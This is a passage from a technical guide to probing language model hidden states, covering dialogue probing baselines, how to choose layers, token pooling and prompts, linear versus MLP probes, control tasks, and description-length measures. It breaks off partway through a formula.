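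Kumar and colleagues go too far in taking this as evidence that ASRoBERTa no longer understands dependency relations, because a classifier trained on the hidden states might still recover the links. The test sentences also came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of edited writing, whereas ASRoBERTa was trained on unpunctuated transcripts full of recognition errors.

Attention also rarely linked one turn to another. If an agent asks for a surname and a date of birth, the model should connect each part of the reply with the right request. ASRoBERTa's attention did so only 10.2% of the time. This rose to 42.6% after the model was trained to judge whether one turn follows another.

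### Words that give the label away

A speaker tag such as "Agent:" makes the speaker task trivial. Even without tags, set phrases like "how may i help you" reveal the role, and the word-sequence baseline measures how well they predict it. All turns from one call should be in the same data split, ideally along with the agent's other calls. Otherwise the probe can learn an agent's name or favourite greeting.

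The transcripts had no question marks, which would have been an obvious cue. All four classes in this task are questions, so the probe only has to identify the type of question, and a good score doesn't show that a model can distinguish questions from statements. The word "or" is often enough to suggest a choice. A classifier restricted to "or" and common question words would show how much such cues contribute.

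A simple string rule is a useful baseline for disfluency. *Using Prosody to Predict Syntactic Structure* (2026) counts a sentence as disfluent if it contains a word twice in a row or one of "um", "uh", "er", "ah" and "hmm". This rule flagged 19.8% of sentences in a set of recorded conversations. The flagged sentences averaged 17.9 words and the others 12.0, so probes also need a length-only baseline. Kumar and colleagues made the task harder by asking annotators to separate fluent from disfluent turns when all the turns contained likely signs of disfluency, including clusters of short pauses.

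Transcription conventions also affect probing scores. *Investigating the Representation of Backchannels and Fillers in Fine-tuned Language Models* (Wang, Lao et al., 2025) notes that researchers often delete fillers to clean their data. Deleting "um" from a transcript removes a cue without making the speaker any more fluent, so scores from cleaned and verbatim transcripts are not comparable.

Some transcripts mark silences, which reveals the pause label. Kumar and colleagues removed these markers, but "let me pull that up okay" still suggests a pause before "okay". They also excluded possibly disfluent turns so that fillers would not help the probe. Their description doesn't make clear whether they did this for both classes. If they did it only for turns with pauses, a filler would indicate no pause. A baseline using only filler counts and another using only turn length would test for this.

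Turn length depends heavily on what the previous speaker asked for. A request for an order number usually gets a short reply, and a request to describe a fault gets a longer one. The word-sequence baseline covers this, and a second baseline could use only the turn's position in the call. For turn taking, the cue is usually at the end. A final "and" suggests that more will follow, while a full stop may only mean that the recogniser detected a silence. A classifier trained on the last two or three words and any punctuation would measure how well these cues predict turn taking.

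The overtalk task has a more basic problem, which is that every overtalk example mixes two people's words, while every other example comes from one speaker. A probe can therefore succeed by detecting scrambled word order, much as in SentEval's BShift task, or a mixture of agent and customer vocabulary. This may be why RoBERTa scored 81.5% without extra training on dialogue. Researchers could test the word-order explanation with a classifier that uses only the probability a small language model assigns to each word. To test the vocabulary explanation, they could use pairs of consecutive turns, one from each speaker, as the examples without overtalk.

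For recognition errors, the natural baseline predicts errors from the word alone, since speech recognisers get some words wrong more often than others. The model's architecture also matters, because a decoder-only model processes "lift" before any later words that would reveal the mistake.

### Dialogue probes before and after large language models

In *Probing Neural Dialog Models for Conversational Understanding*, Saleh, Deutsch and colleagues (2020) used eight tasks, including question type, contradiction, intent and sentiment, to probe models trained to generate replies. Averaged pretrained word vectors scored 74.5% across the tasks, nearly as high as the best large model, which scored 75.9% and only when the probe received both the model's own word vectors and its encoder states. Shuffling the turns in the training dialogues changed average scores by at most about two points, so the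 models had learned little from turn order that these tasks could detect.

Wu and Xiong (2020), in *Probing Task-Oriented Dialogue Representation from Language Models*, probed 12 frozen models on booking dialogues and user requests. Most scored above 75% micro F1, which pools the predictions for all labels, at identifying what the system's turn was doing, such as recommending or confirming a booking. All scored below 30% at identifying which details the turn mentioned, such as price range or departure time. The two strongest models had both been trained to choose the right reply to a message. Wu and Xiong also clustered the hidden states without using labels. GPT-2's clusters matched the labels poorly despite its respectable classifier scores, so a property can be easy for a probe to recover without forming neat clusters.

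Wang and colleagues compared models before and after fine-tuning on spoken dialogue. In BERT, GPT-2, Llama-3 8B and Qwen-3 8B, the hidden states of words like "uh-huh" and "um" generally formed clearer clusters after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models also produced more of these words. The clearer clusters show that fine-tuning reorganised the hidden states, but a probe might not recover more information from them.

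Recent probes that follow a conversation over time can also rely on superficial cues. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) used linear probes on Llama-3.2-3B to track whether one person was persuading another to donate to charity. In one conversation where persuasion failed, the predicted chance of success fell when the listener refused, then rose when the two exchanged a friendly goodbye. Rescoring the conversations without their closing turns would show how much the probe depends on these goodbyes.

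*Synchronization and Turn-Taking in Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models* (Riera, Brusco and colleagues, 2026) simulated calls between two copies of Moshi, a speech model that can listen while talking. Probes predicted when a stretch of speech would end and who would speak next. Fine-tuning made little difference to either score. Both scores stayed above chance even when the probes had only activations from almost two seconds earlier, perhaps because the simulated calls had such regular timing. The researchers trained control probes on shuffled labels, but this cannot rule out timing as a cue, because shuffling also breaks the link between timing and labels. A baseline that uses only the time since the last change of speaker could test whether timing alone explains the scores.

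*LATENT-IM* (Avsian, Dokme and colleagues, 2026) has the fullest set of baselines. It tried to predict a speaker's next conversational move from frozen speech models, using three collections of cooperative tasks. One was MapTask, in which one person describes a route and the other draws it. The five possible moves for the person following instructions were to acknowledge, check, explain, query or reply. The study averaged the hidden states within each earlier turn and gave them either to an ordinary probe or to a small recurrent network, the "controller", which carries information from turn to turn.

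| Input used for the prediction | MapTask | FindTask | CReST | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (most common move) | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Words of the last five turns | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Previous move, labelled by people | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| The model's input word vectors, probe | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Hidden states, probe | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
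| Hidden states, controller | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Avsian and colleagues conclude that the frozen model computes the state of the dialogue and the controller just reads it. The table gives modest support for this. A probe on word vectors from the input layer, before the model processes any context, scores only one point lower on average than a probe on hidden states. The controller has a larger advantage on FindTask, where it beats the ordinary probe by eight points, but that test set has only 156 turns, so the lead amounts to about a dozen turns.

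The highest achievable accuracy on this task is also low, because people respond differently to the same words. After "do you see what I mean", one person in the data answered "yeah" and another asked a question. Where people's choices varied most, the controller scored 0.46, while always choosing the most common human move would have scored 0.49.

In a separate test, a single direction in the hidden states detected with an AUROC of 0.95 whether a speaker was about to end their turn. A detector that used only pauses reached 0.932, but it had to wait for the speaker to go silent.

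The researchers also intervened on the models. In Qwen2.5-Omni, adding a direction associated with queries raised the share of replies that were queries from 5% to 96%, so that direction affects the output. But it came from the change in hidden states at the start of a reply, not from the averaged states that the controller receives. The intervention therefore does not show that the model uses the information behind the controller's predictions.

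## Choosing the layer, the token position and the prompt

A probe usually receives only a small part of what the model computes. For the ten-token sentence about the cancelled order, a 32-layer model computes 320 hidden states, and the probe might receive one of them or the average of ten. The researcher has to choose the layer, the token position and any text to add around the sentence, and keep those choices the same for both models.

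### Why the final layer is a poor default

Most software returns the final layer's hidden states by default, so many studies probe only those. But the final layer mainly helps the model predict the next or missing token, and other information may be easier to recover from earlier layers. In *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) ran the ten SentEval tasks on each of BERT's 12 layers. Their probes used the hidden state of the marker at the start of every input. They also tested a version of BERT with random weights. The table gives accuracies in percent.

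| Task | Layer 1 | Best layer | Layer 12 | Layer 12, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentLen | 93.9 | 96.2 (layer 3) | 69.5 | 90.9 |
| WC | 24.9 | 69.8 (layer 4) | 49.1 | 0.1 |
| TreeDepth | 35.9 | 41.3 (layer 6) | 34.7 | 27.8 |
| TopConst | 63.6 | 84.1 (layer 7) | 76.5 | 39.3 |
| BShift | 50.3 | 87.0 (layer 9) | 86.4 | 50.0 |
| Tense | 82.2 | 90.0 (layer 9) | 89.5 | 61.8 |
| SubjNum | 77.6 | 88.1 (layer 6) | 84.0 | 63.8 |
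| ObjNum | 76.7 | 82.2 (layer 7) | 78.7 | 60.3 |
| SOMO | 49.9 | 65.2 (layer 12) | 65.2 | 49.9 |
| CoordInv | 53.9 | 78.7 (layer 9) | 74.9 | 49.5 |

A probe on layer 3 of BERT recovers sentence length almost perfectly, but testing only layer 12 would suggest that BERT preserves length worse than a random network. Final-layer scores can also change when information only moves between layers. If fine-tuning shifted the scores one layer later, so that layer 12 of the tuned model matched layer 11 of the original, the final-layer score would rise by 4.4 points on SentLen and 3.8 on TopConst, and fall by 6.3 on WC. The best score across all layers would stay the same on all three tasks.

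Jawahar and colleagues' results clearly support their conclusion that BERT encodes surface information in its lower layers, but not their conclusion that it encodes syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. The best layers for the three syntactic tasks are 6, 7 and 9, and those for the five semantic tasks are 6, 7, 9, 9 and 12. Accuracy on the tense task barely changes from layer 5 onwards.

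Scores can differ even when the layer and token are the same. Zhou and colleagues also probed BERT's opening marker, but their WC score never exceeded 20%, compared with 69.8% here. The difference may come from the probe, its training or the version of BERT, so pooling cannot fully explain their low score.

A probe on one layer can also miss information that is spread over several. To avoid this, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, gave their probes a weighted mixture of all the layers of BERT-large, which has 24:

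$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s^{(\ell)} h_i^{(\ell)}$$

Here $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $\ell$, the weights $s^{(\ell)}$ are positive and add up to one, and $\gamma$ rescales the result. Training sets $s^{(\ell)}$ and $\gamma$ together with the probe's own weights. As a second measure, the researchers let the probe use one more layer at a time and recorded how much F1 improved.

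Both measures put the tasks in the same general order: parts of speech, phrases, links between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). But for many tasks, F1 improved most in layers 1 to 7, while the largest mixture weights were in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to examples easy enough to solve from shallow cues.

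The best layer depends partly on the difficulty of the test sentences. In a separate test, Jawahar and colleagues predicted whether a verb was singular or plural. When no noun of the opposite number came between the subject and the verb, layer 1 reached 90.9% accuracy. With one such noun, as in "the keys to the cabinet are", layer 1 reached 40.4% and layer 8 reached 75.7%.

### Layer profiles in decoder-only models

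Later studies of larger models also find that how accuracy changes across layers depends on the property being probed. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They predicted each word's lemma (its dictionary form, such as "cancel" for "cancelled") and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. Linear probes predicted the lemma with 0.8 to 1.0 accuracy in the first layers, but accuracy fell with depth. Accuracy on inflection stayed between 0.9 and 1.0 in all layers. Both patterns appeared in foundation and instruction-tuned models.

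The early lemma scores are unsurprising, because the input vector for a word already identifies that word. Lemma probes also did little better than probes trained on randomly assigned labels, so memorising words may account for much of their accuracy.

*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026) used five SentEval tasks to probe every layer of six OPT and Pythia models for sentence-level information. Scores on SentLen and WC fell with depth. Scores on BShift, SOMO and CoordInv peaked near the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways the hidden states vary. That layer was 13 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B and 25 of 40 in OPT-13B, so a rule such as "use the layer halfway up" doesn't carry over well between model families. Next-token prediction kept improving up to the last layer.

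Earlier layers also have an advantage on practical tasks. In *Layer by Layer* (2025), some intermediate layer beat the final one on nearly every task in a large text-embedding benchmark, by 2% to 16% on average.

Tikhomirova and Wulff (*Where meaning lives*, 2026) show that the profile also depends on the text around a word. They probed ten models for 58 properties of single words, including frequency, concreteness and emotional tone. They took each word's hidden state from the word alone, from the question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", or from 50 natural sentences, averaging over the sentences. They mainly measured how much better a probe predicted the real values than shuffled ones.

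By this measure, the final layer was not the best for any combination of model and property. In the five decoders, which have 14 to 32 billion parameters, under 1% of the best layers were in the last fifth of the network. In the five encoders, the share was 7.4%, but it rose to 29.7% when the shuffled score was not subtracted, so the best layer also depends on the measure.

Adding context raised the scores and made them vary less across layers, while isolated words gave sharper peaks in later layers. The differences between extraction methods were about as large as those between models. A study that used only isolated words could therefore locate a property in the wrong layers.

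Probing every layer takes little extra compute, because a single pass through the model produces all the hidden states. For one SentEval task of 120,000 sentences, saving one vector of 4,096 numbers per sentence from the input and each of 32 layers takes about 32 gigabytes at two bytes per number. A researcher who needs a single score can choose the layer on the validation set and report the scores for all layers beside it.

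### The last token or the average

In a decoder-only model, a hidden state can contain information only from its own token and earlier ones. For example, if each word in "The parcel they want arrived yesterday" is one token, the hidden state at "parcel" can contain information from "The" and "parcel", but not from the words that follow.

| Hidden state of | Words that can contribute | Is the main verb among them? |
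|---|---|---|
| The | The | no |
| parcel | The parcel | no |
| they | The parcel they | no |
| want | The parcel they want | no |
| arrived | The parcel they want arrived | yes |
| yesterday | The parcel they want arrived yesterday | yes |

Only the last hidden state can reflect the whole sentence. The first four of the six hidden states come before "arrived", so they cannot contain its tense, and one of them belongs to the present-tense verb "want". Averaging all six therefore dilutes the main verb's tense. It also favours early words, since "The" can affect all six hidden states and "yesterday" only one. But averaging preserves details of individual words that the last hidden state may have lost.

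The last token also has weaknesses. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) points out that a decoder learns to predict the next token, not to summarise the sentence in its last hidden state. In *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025), last-token vectors performed much worse as texts got longer. SentEval sentences have at most 28 words, so length is probably a bigger problem for long turns in a customer call than for SentEval.

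The last token is also often a punctuation mark, and *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) cites sensitivity to punctuation as a reason to prefer averages. In SentEval's TopConst task, a final question mark alone can reveal the class of questions.

No pooling method does best in every direct comparison. *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) tested six on instruction-tuned Llama models. In classifying film reviews from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative with the 8B model, the last token reached 95.3% and the best alternative 96.1%, a difference within the margin of error. In classifying texts by six emotions, the last token reached 68.9%, while a vector that joined the mean, maximum and minimum of every coordinate reached 86.9%.

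That vector is three times as long as a hidden state, but the maximum alone reached 86.6%, so length doesn't explain the gap. Both scores came from the first layer, where hidden states still mostly reflect individual words. The emotion task may therefore require little more than spotting emotional words, which a maximum does well.

Other studies found smaller differences:

- In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), averaging gave linear probes no advantage over the last token in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.3-70B, and its scores were less stable.
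- In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), averaging raised the AUROC for sentiment by 0.006 to 0.015, which was not statistically significant. Max pooling was always worse, but that test reused a direction fitted to the last token.
- In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token worked best for detecting environmental topics, and max pooling worked best for social and governance topics.

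The last token is a reasonable main choice for short sentences and properties of the whole sentence, with the average over tokens as a second measurement. If a tuned model scores lower than its base model on the last token but not on the average, tuning may have moved the information to other tokens without removing it.

Many tokenizers put an opening marker before the text. In a decoder-only model, the text after it cannot affect this marker's hidden state, so the state is the same vector $c$ for every sentence. Including it in an average over $n$ tokens adds $c/n$, which reveals the sentence's length and makes SentLen easier. Leaving the marker out of the average avoids this.

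If the software pads shorter sentences on the right, the last position is padding for all but the longest sentences in the batch. The researcher then has to use the attention mask, which marks the padding, to find each sentence's last real token.

### What a prompt adds to the measurement

Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed format called a chat template. Special markers show where each message begins and who wrote it, and a system message with general instructions often comes first. A researcher can give the model a bare sentence or wrap it in this template as a user's message.

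In a decoder-only model, a sentence's hidden states depend on the text before it but not on the text after it. Text after the sentence does change which token is last. A chat template usually ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the hidden state there helps determine the first word of the reply, so a probe at that position may recover information about the coming reply as well as the sentence. Some templates, such as Llama 3.2's, insert the current date by default, so the same code can produce different hidden states on different days.

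Bare sentences are unusual input for a chat model, while a foundation model may have had little or no training on the chat template's markers. A comparison between the two should therefore use bare text as the main condition and the template as a second one. If both models had chat training, the template puts neither at a disadvantage, but bare text still avoids mixing the sentence with the reply.

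An instruction that names the probed property changes what the probe measures. If the input begins "Is the main verb in the past or the present tense?", the model may work out the answer and encode it at the end of the prompt, where the probe can pick it up. The probe then tests whether the model can compute tense on request, rather than whether it encodes tense without being asked.

Amini and Ciaramita (2023), in *In-Context Probing*, use this effect to build better classifiers. They put an instruction and a text into Flan-T5, summed the hidden states from its encoder and trained a logistic regression on the result. They compared this with probing the text alone in the largest model, which has 11 billion parameters. The instruction sometimes made a property easier to recover. To match the model's own answers on whether two medical questions meant the same thing, the probe needed 40 training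 examples with the instruction and 80 without it. For hate speech and claims about climate change, 40 examples were enough either way.

The exact wording of the prompt mattered less for the probes. Across five versions of each instruction, the largest model's probe scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.2 points of macro F1. Scores for the model's own answers varied far more, and on one task they fell close to chance after minor changes to the wording.

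When comparing a base model with a tuned one, the bigger concern is whether the prompt includes an instruction. An instruction-tuned model could score higher on a probe with an instruction just because it follows instructions better, even if tuning had not changed how it encodes ordinary sentences. Researchers can test with and without the instruction, but should report the results separately.

*A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* describes PromptEOL, a template that prompts the model for what a sentence "means in one word". The hidden state at the end of the prompt is a usable sentence vector without any training, but even this general prompt may favour the sentence's topic over properties such as length or tense.

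### Hidden states are much narrower than logits

A model's final output for each token is a list of logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. Logits are easy to save by mistake in place of hidden states because both have one row per token, but they differ in the number of columns. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers per hidden state and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so for a ten-token sentence the hidden states form a 10 by 4,096 table and the logits a 10 by 128,256 table. The hidden states of most large open models are a few thousand numbers wide. Among the decoders that Tikhomirova and Wulff tested, the widths range from 2,880 for GPT-OSS-20B to 5,376 for Gemma-3-27B.

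In Llama, the logits are $z = Uh$, where $h$ is the final hidden state after normalisation and $U$ has one row per vocabulary token. A linear probe with weights $w$ on the logits computes

$$w^\top z = (U^\top w)^\top h$$

which is also a linear probe on $h$. The logits therefore offer a linear probe nothing new, but they make it 31 times as large. The scores can still differ, because $U$ stretches some directions more than others, and that affects both training and any penalty on large weights. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) found such a shift for parts of speech, which accounted for a larger share of the measured structure after this step than before it.

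Logits do help answer the separate question of whether the model's own output step can extract the information. In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) applied three tests of grammar to the same sentences in seven models. Overall, trained probes did at least as well as the output step, which did at least as well as the models' actual answers. In instruction-tuned models, the output step could not extract the structure until about ten layers after a probe could. A study that applied the output step to intermediate layers would therefore place the same information much deeper in the network than a study that used probes.

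### A specification that two labs could reproduce

A layer number alone is not enough to repeat an experiment. Some researchers call the input vectors layer 0, while Di Palma and colleagues seem to use that name for the output of the first layer. They cut the 8B model down to "layer 0" and report 743 million parameters, which matches the input vectors plus one layer. Results also depend on where within the layer the probe is applied. Li and Subramani used the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. When they probed the output of the attention step instead, lemmas were much harder to recover in the middle layers.

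Pooling and probes also vary between studies that use the same tasks. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) averages over all real tokens and uses an MLP probe with 128 hidden units. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello use the last token and a linear probe. Their version of SentLen also has three classes instead of the original six, so scores from the two studies are not comparable.

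The following settings would suit a comparison between Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a LoRA-tuned version of it. All the probe settings except the five random starts come from Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello.

| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
| Models | Exact versions of both sets of weights and the tokenizer; LoRA weights switched on; 16-bit numbers |
| Text | The sentence exactly as in the SentEval file, with one opening marker and no template or instruction |
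| Hidden states | The input vectors and the residual stream after each of the 32 layers, before the final normalisation |
| Main token position | The last real token of the sentence |
| Second token position | The average over all real tokens except the opening marker |
| Scaling | Each coordinate shifted to mean 0 and scaled to standard deviation 1, using the training sentences only, separately for each model and layer |
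| Data | The original split of 100,000, 10,000 and 10,000 sentences, with the number of sentences per label |
| Probe | Linear; the Adam training method with a learning rate of 0.005; 15 passes through the data, keeping the one with the best validation accuracy; five random starts |
| Layer for a single score | The base model's best layer on the validation set, used for both models, with both full profiles |
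| Second prompt condition | The chat template with a fixed date and system message, with separate scores for the last token of the sentence and of the prompt |

Scaling matters because a few coordinates can dominate a hidden state. Li and Subramani found that a single direction accounted for at least 90% of the variance in the middle layer of Pythia-6.9B. The final normalisation also needs care, because the Transformers library applies it only to the last set of Llama's hidden states.

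Before training probes, each lab should confirm that the model produces 33 vectors of 4,096 numbers at each token position in every sentence. A sentence should produce the same vectors, apart from rounding, whether it is run alone or in a batch. The tuned model's vectors should differ from the base model's, because identical vectors usually mean the LoRA weights did not load. The labs can then exchange the vectors for ten sentences. If these match, any remaining disagreement in the scores probably comes from the data split or the probe.

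## Choosing a linear or small-MLP probe and testing what its score means

A linear probe and an MLP probe can get different scores on the same hidden states. A score is also open to interpretation, because a probe may succeed by memorising words or by picking up an obvious cue in the text. A good choice of probe reduces these risks, and several easy checks help to detect them.

### Counting a probe's parameters

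The number of parameters in a probe roughly indicates how much it can learn. With two labels, a linear probe needs only one weighted sum, because only the difference between the labels' scores matters. On a hidden state of 5,120 numbers, it has 5,121 parameters (one weight per number and one constant), while an MLP probe with 200 hidden units has about 1.02 million. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) gives 4,097 parameters for a linear probe and 1,049,089 for an MLP with 256 hidden units, both on the 4,096-wide hidden states of Qwen3.5-9B.

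The count also depends on the number of labels. These are the figures for three SentEval tasks on a 5,120-wide hidden state:

| Probe | Tense (2 labels) | TopConst (20 labels) | WC (1,000 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5,121 | 102,420 | 5,121,000 |
| MLP, 20 hidden units | 102,441 | 102,840 | 123,420 |
| MLP, 200 hidden units | 1,024,401 | 1,028,220 | 1,225,200 |

On WC, the linear probe has four times as many parameters as the larger MLP, but it can't learn a curved boundary. Calling a probe "simple" can therefore mean that it has few parameters or that its boundaries are straight, and a report should specify which.

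Even a linear probe can memorise a small dataset. With 5,121 parameters, it can fit any labels, including random ones, on up to 5,121 training sentences, unless some of their hidden states are redundant. A researcher with 2,000 labelled customer turns should therefore expect perfect training accuracy and ignore it. A penalty on large weights, with its strength chosen on validation data, limits this memorisation.

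An even simpler probe takes the average hidden state of each class and assigns a new sentence to the nearer average, measured along the line between them. It learns only these two averages, so a good score is hard to attribute to the probe itself. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares this probe with a logistic regression and a 128-unit MLP at the same layer.

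### The dispute over simple and powerful probes

Hewitt and Liang (2019) explain in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the hidden states preserve the whole sentence, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. A high score might then reflect the probe's learning more than anything the language model has done.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, which is the number of bits that the hidden state $R$ reveals about the property $T$:

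$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the hidden state, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. We can't compute $H(T \mid R)$ directly, but a probe's expected cross-entropy (its average prediction loss, in bits) can't be lower than $H(T \mid R)$. On the balanced tense task, $H(T)$ is 1 bit. If a linear probe has a cross-entropy of 0.4 bits, the hidden states contain at least 0.6 bits about tense, and if an MLP probe has a cross-entropy of 0.3 bits, they contain at least 0.7. The lower cross-entropy gives a tighter estimate, so restricting the probe only makes the estimate worse.

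By the data processing inequality, hidden states can't contain more information about tense than the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues assume that different sentences never produce exactly the same hidden states, so someone could in principle reconstruct the sentence from them. Under this assumption, the hidden states contain exactly as much information about tense as the sentence. This applies to a base model, its tuned version and, almost certainly, a copy with random weights, so a perfect probe would give all three the same score.

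A difference in scores must therefore come from how easily an imperfect probe can extract the property. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this interpretation and call for a more rigorous definition of ease of extraction. They trained large MLP probes to predict parts of speech in 11 languages, using either multilingual BERT's hidden states or fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every context. BERT's hidden states should contain at least as much information, because they also identify the word, but in six languages the probes recovered slightly less from them. Even these powerful probes were measuring ease of extraction, because they had limited training data.

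This favours using a restricted probe and stating its limits when comparing a base model with a tuned one. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites a similar position, that the same accuracy is different evidence depending on the probe's complexity.

In practice, the choice often makes little difference:

- *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found that MLP probes did no better than linear ones at telling apart three kinds of failure in medical language models.
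- In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), nonlinear probes were more accurate overall but led to the same conclusions.
- Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, could not reliably distinguish a logistic regression from a 20-unit MLP on BShift with BERT, even with 16,384 test sentences.
- *Refit the Probe* (2026) had mixed results. An MLP raised accuracy from 0.804 to 0.852 in one model and lowered it from 0.560 to 0.525 in another.

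An MLP sometimes scores higher than a simpler probe. When Hewitt and Liang predicted which word each word depends on, an MLP reached 92.3% and their simplest probe reached 89.0%. Zhou and Srikumar (2021) warn in *DIRECTPROBE* that one model's hidden states may suit a linear probe while another's need a nonlinear one. They tested this by grouping words with the same part of speech into clusters that didn't overlap with clusters for other parts of speech. Four models needed 17 clusters, one for each part of speech, but RoBERTa-large needed 1,487. The practical effect was small, because a linear classifier still fitted 99.97% of RoBERTa-large's training words.

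A linear probe is a good main choice, with a small MLP (10 to 50 hidden units) as a second measurement on both the base and fine-tuned models. If the linear score falls after fine-tuning and the MLP score doesn't, the property is probably still there but harder to separate with a linear boundary. *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* (Zhu et al.) tried seven classifiers on each set of hidden states and kept the one with the best validation accuracy. This gives each model its best score, but it could mean comparing a decision tree on one model with an MLP on the other. Reporting each type of probe separately avoids this.

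### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang's control task measures how well a probe can memorise. For part-of-speech tagging, it works as follows:

1. List every distinct word in the training, validation and test sets.
2. Give each word a random tag, drawing the tags in roughly their real proportions. The word "walk" might become a preposition.
3. Relabel the data so that every "walk" is a preposition, whatever the context.
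4. Train the same kind of probe with the same settings on these labels, and subtract its test accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

No rule connects the words with their random tags, so the probe can only memorise the pairs. It has to guess the tags of test words that were not in the training set, which limits its accuracy.

Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict one of 45 tags from the first layer of ELMo. In the table, dropout means randomly switching off parts of the probe's input and hidden layer during training. The restricted linear probe compresses the hidden state to ten numbers before predicting the tag.

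| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to ten numbers | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units, dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP beats the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real task but by 21.6 on the control task, so its extra capacity mostly makes it better at memorising. Shrinking it to ten hidden units removes much of that ability while barely reducing accuracy. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes, doesn't help here. Low selectivity shows that the MLP could have memorised words on the real task, but doesn't prove that it did.

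Pimentel and colleagues object that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes by selectivity favours ones that are bad at memorising. They argue that memorising words is part of knowing a language, so a probe shouldn't lose credit for it. This is a good argument against choosing a probe by selectivity alone, but the control score is still useful because researchers need to know whether memorised words could explain a result.

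Control accuracy depends on the hidden states as well as the probe, which is a more serious problem for comparing models. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but its selectivity was higher (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer. Fine-tuning could likewise raise selectivity by making words harder to identify, even if the probe recovered parts of speech exactly as well as before. Reports should therefore give the real and control accuracies separately.

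*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found another case where selectivity was misleading. Its method, which gets the label by prompting the language model, scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. This gap (its selectivity) made it look like the worst of the methods compared, but other evidence in the same study suggested otherwise.

Control tasks for whole sentences need a feature that recurs across sentences. For Tense, a researcher could randomly assign "past" or "present" to each first word, so every sentence beginning with "She" gets the same label. For customer calls, the feature could be the turn's position in the call. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses position this way. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will work when copied into another run,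 and states from earlier in the reasoning work more often.

One control gives every state at the same position the same random label, which tests whether the probe can recover position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that position is the only useful cue left. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat this second control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model, so they must have recovered something besides position. The second control would also suit the conversational tasks, where position is often a strong cue.

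Shuffling all the labels is a weaker test. If the labels follow no rule, no probe can beat chance on new sentences, however much it memorises, so selectivity is just accuracy minus chance. Shuffling is still useful for finding mistakes, such as test sentences that leaked into the training set. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a control task only as one that assigns random labels to inputs, which would include this weaker version. A probe that uses a shortcut, such as the most common tense in the sentence, would also be highly selective, so the survey goes too far in saying that high selectivity shows that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

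### Description length

Accuracy shows how well a probe does after training, but not how many examples it needed. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures both by treating probing as data compression. Suppose two people have the hidden states for 100,000 sentences. Only one has the tense labels, and she wants to send them to the other in as few bits as possible.

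The sender transmits the first 100 labels at one bit each. Both people then train identical probes on those 100 sentences and use the probe's probabilities to encode the next 100 labels. A label to which the probe gave a probability of 83% costs about 0.27 bits, while one to which it gave 17% costs about 2.6. They retrain on all 200 sentences, encode the next 200 labels, and continue with larger and larger blocks. Voita and Titov also start with 0.1% of the data and roughly double the amount sent at each step. The total is called the online code length:

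$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{S} \; \sum_{j \in B_b} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{b-1}(y_j \mid h_j)}$$

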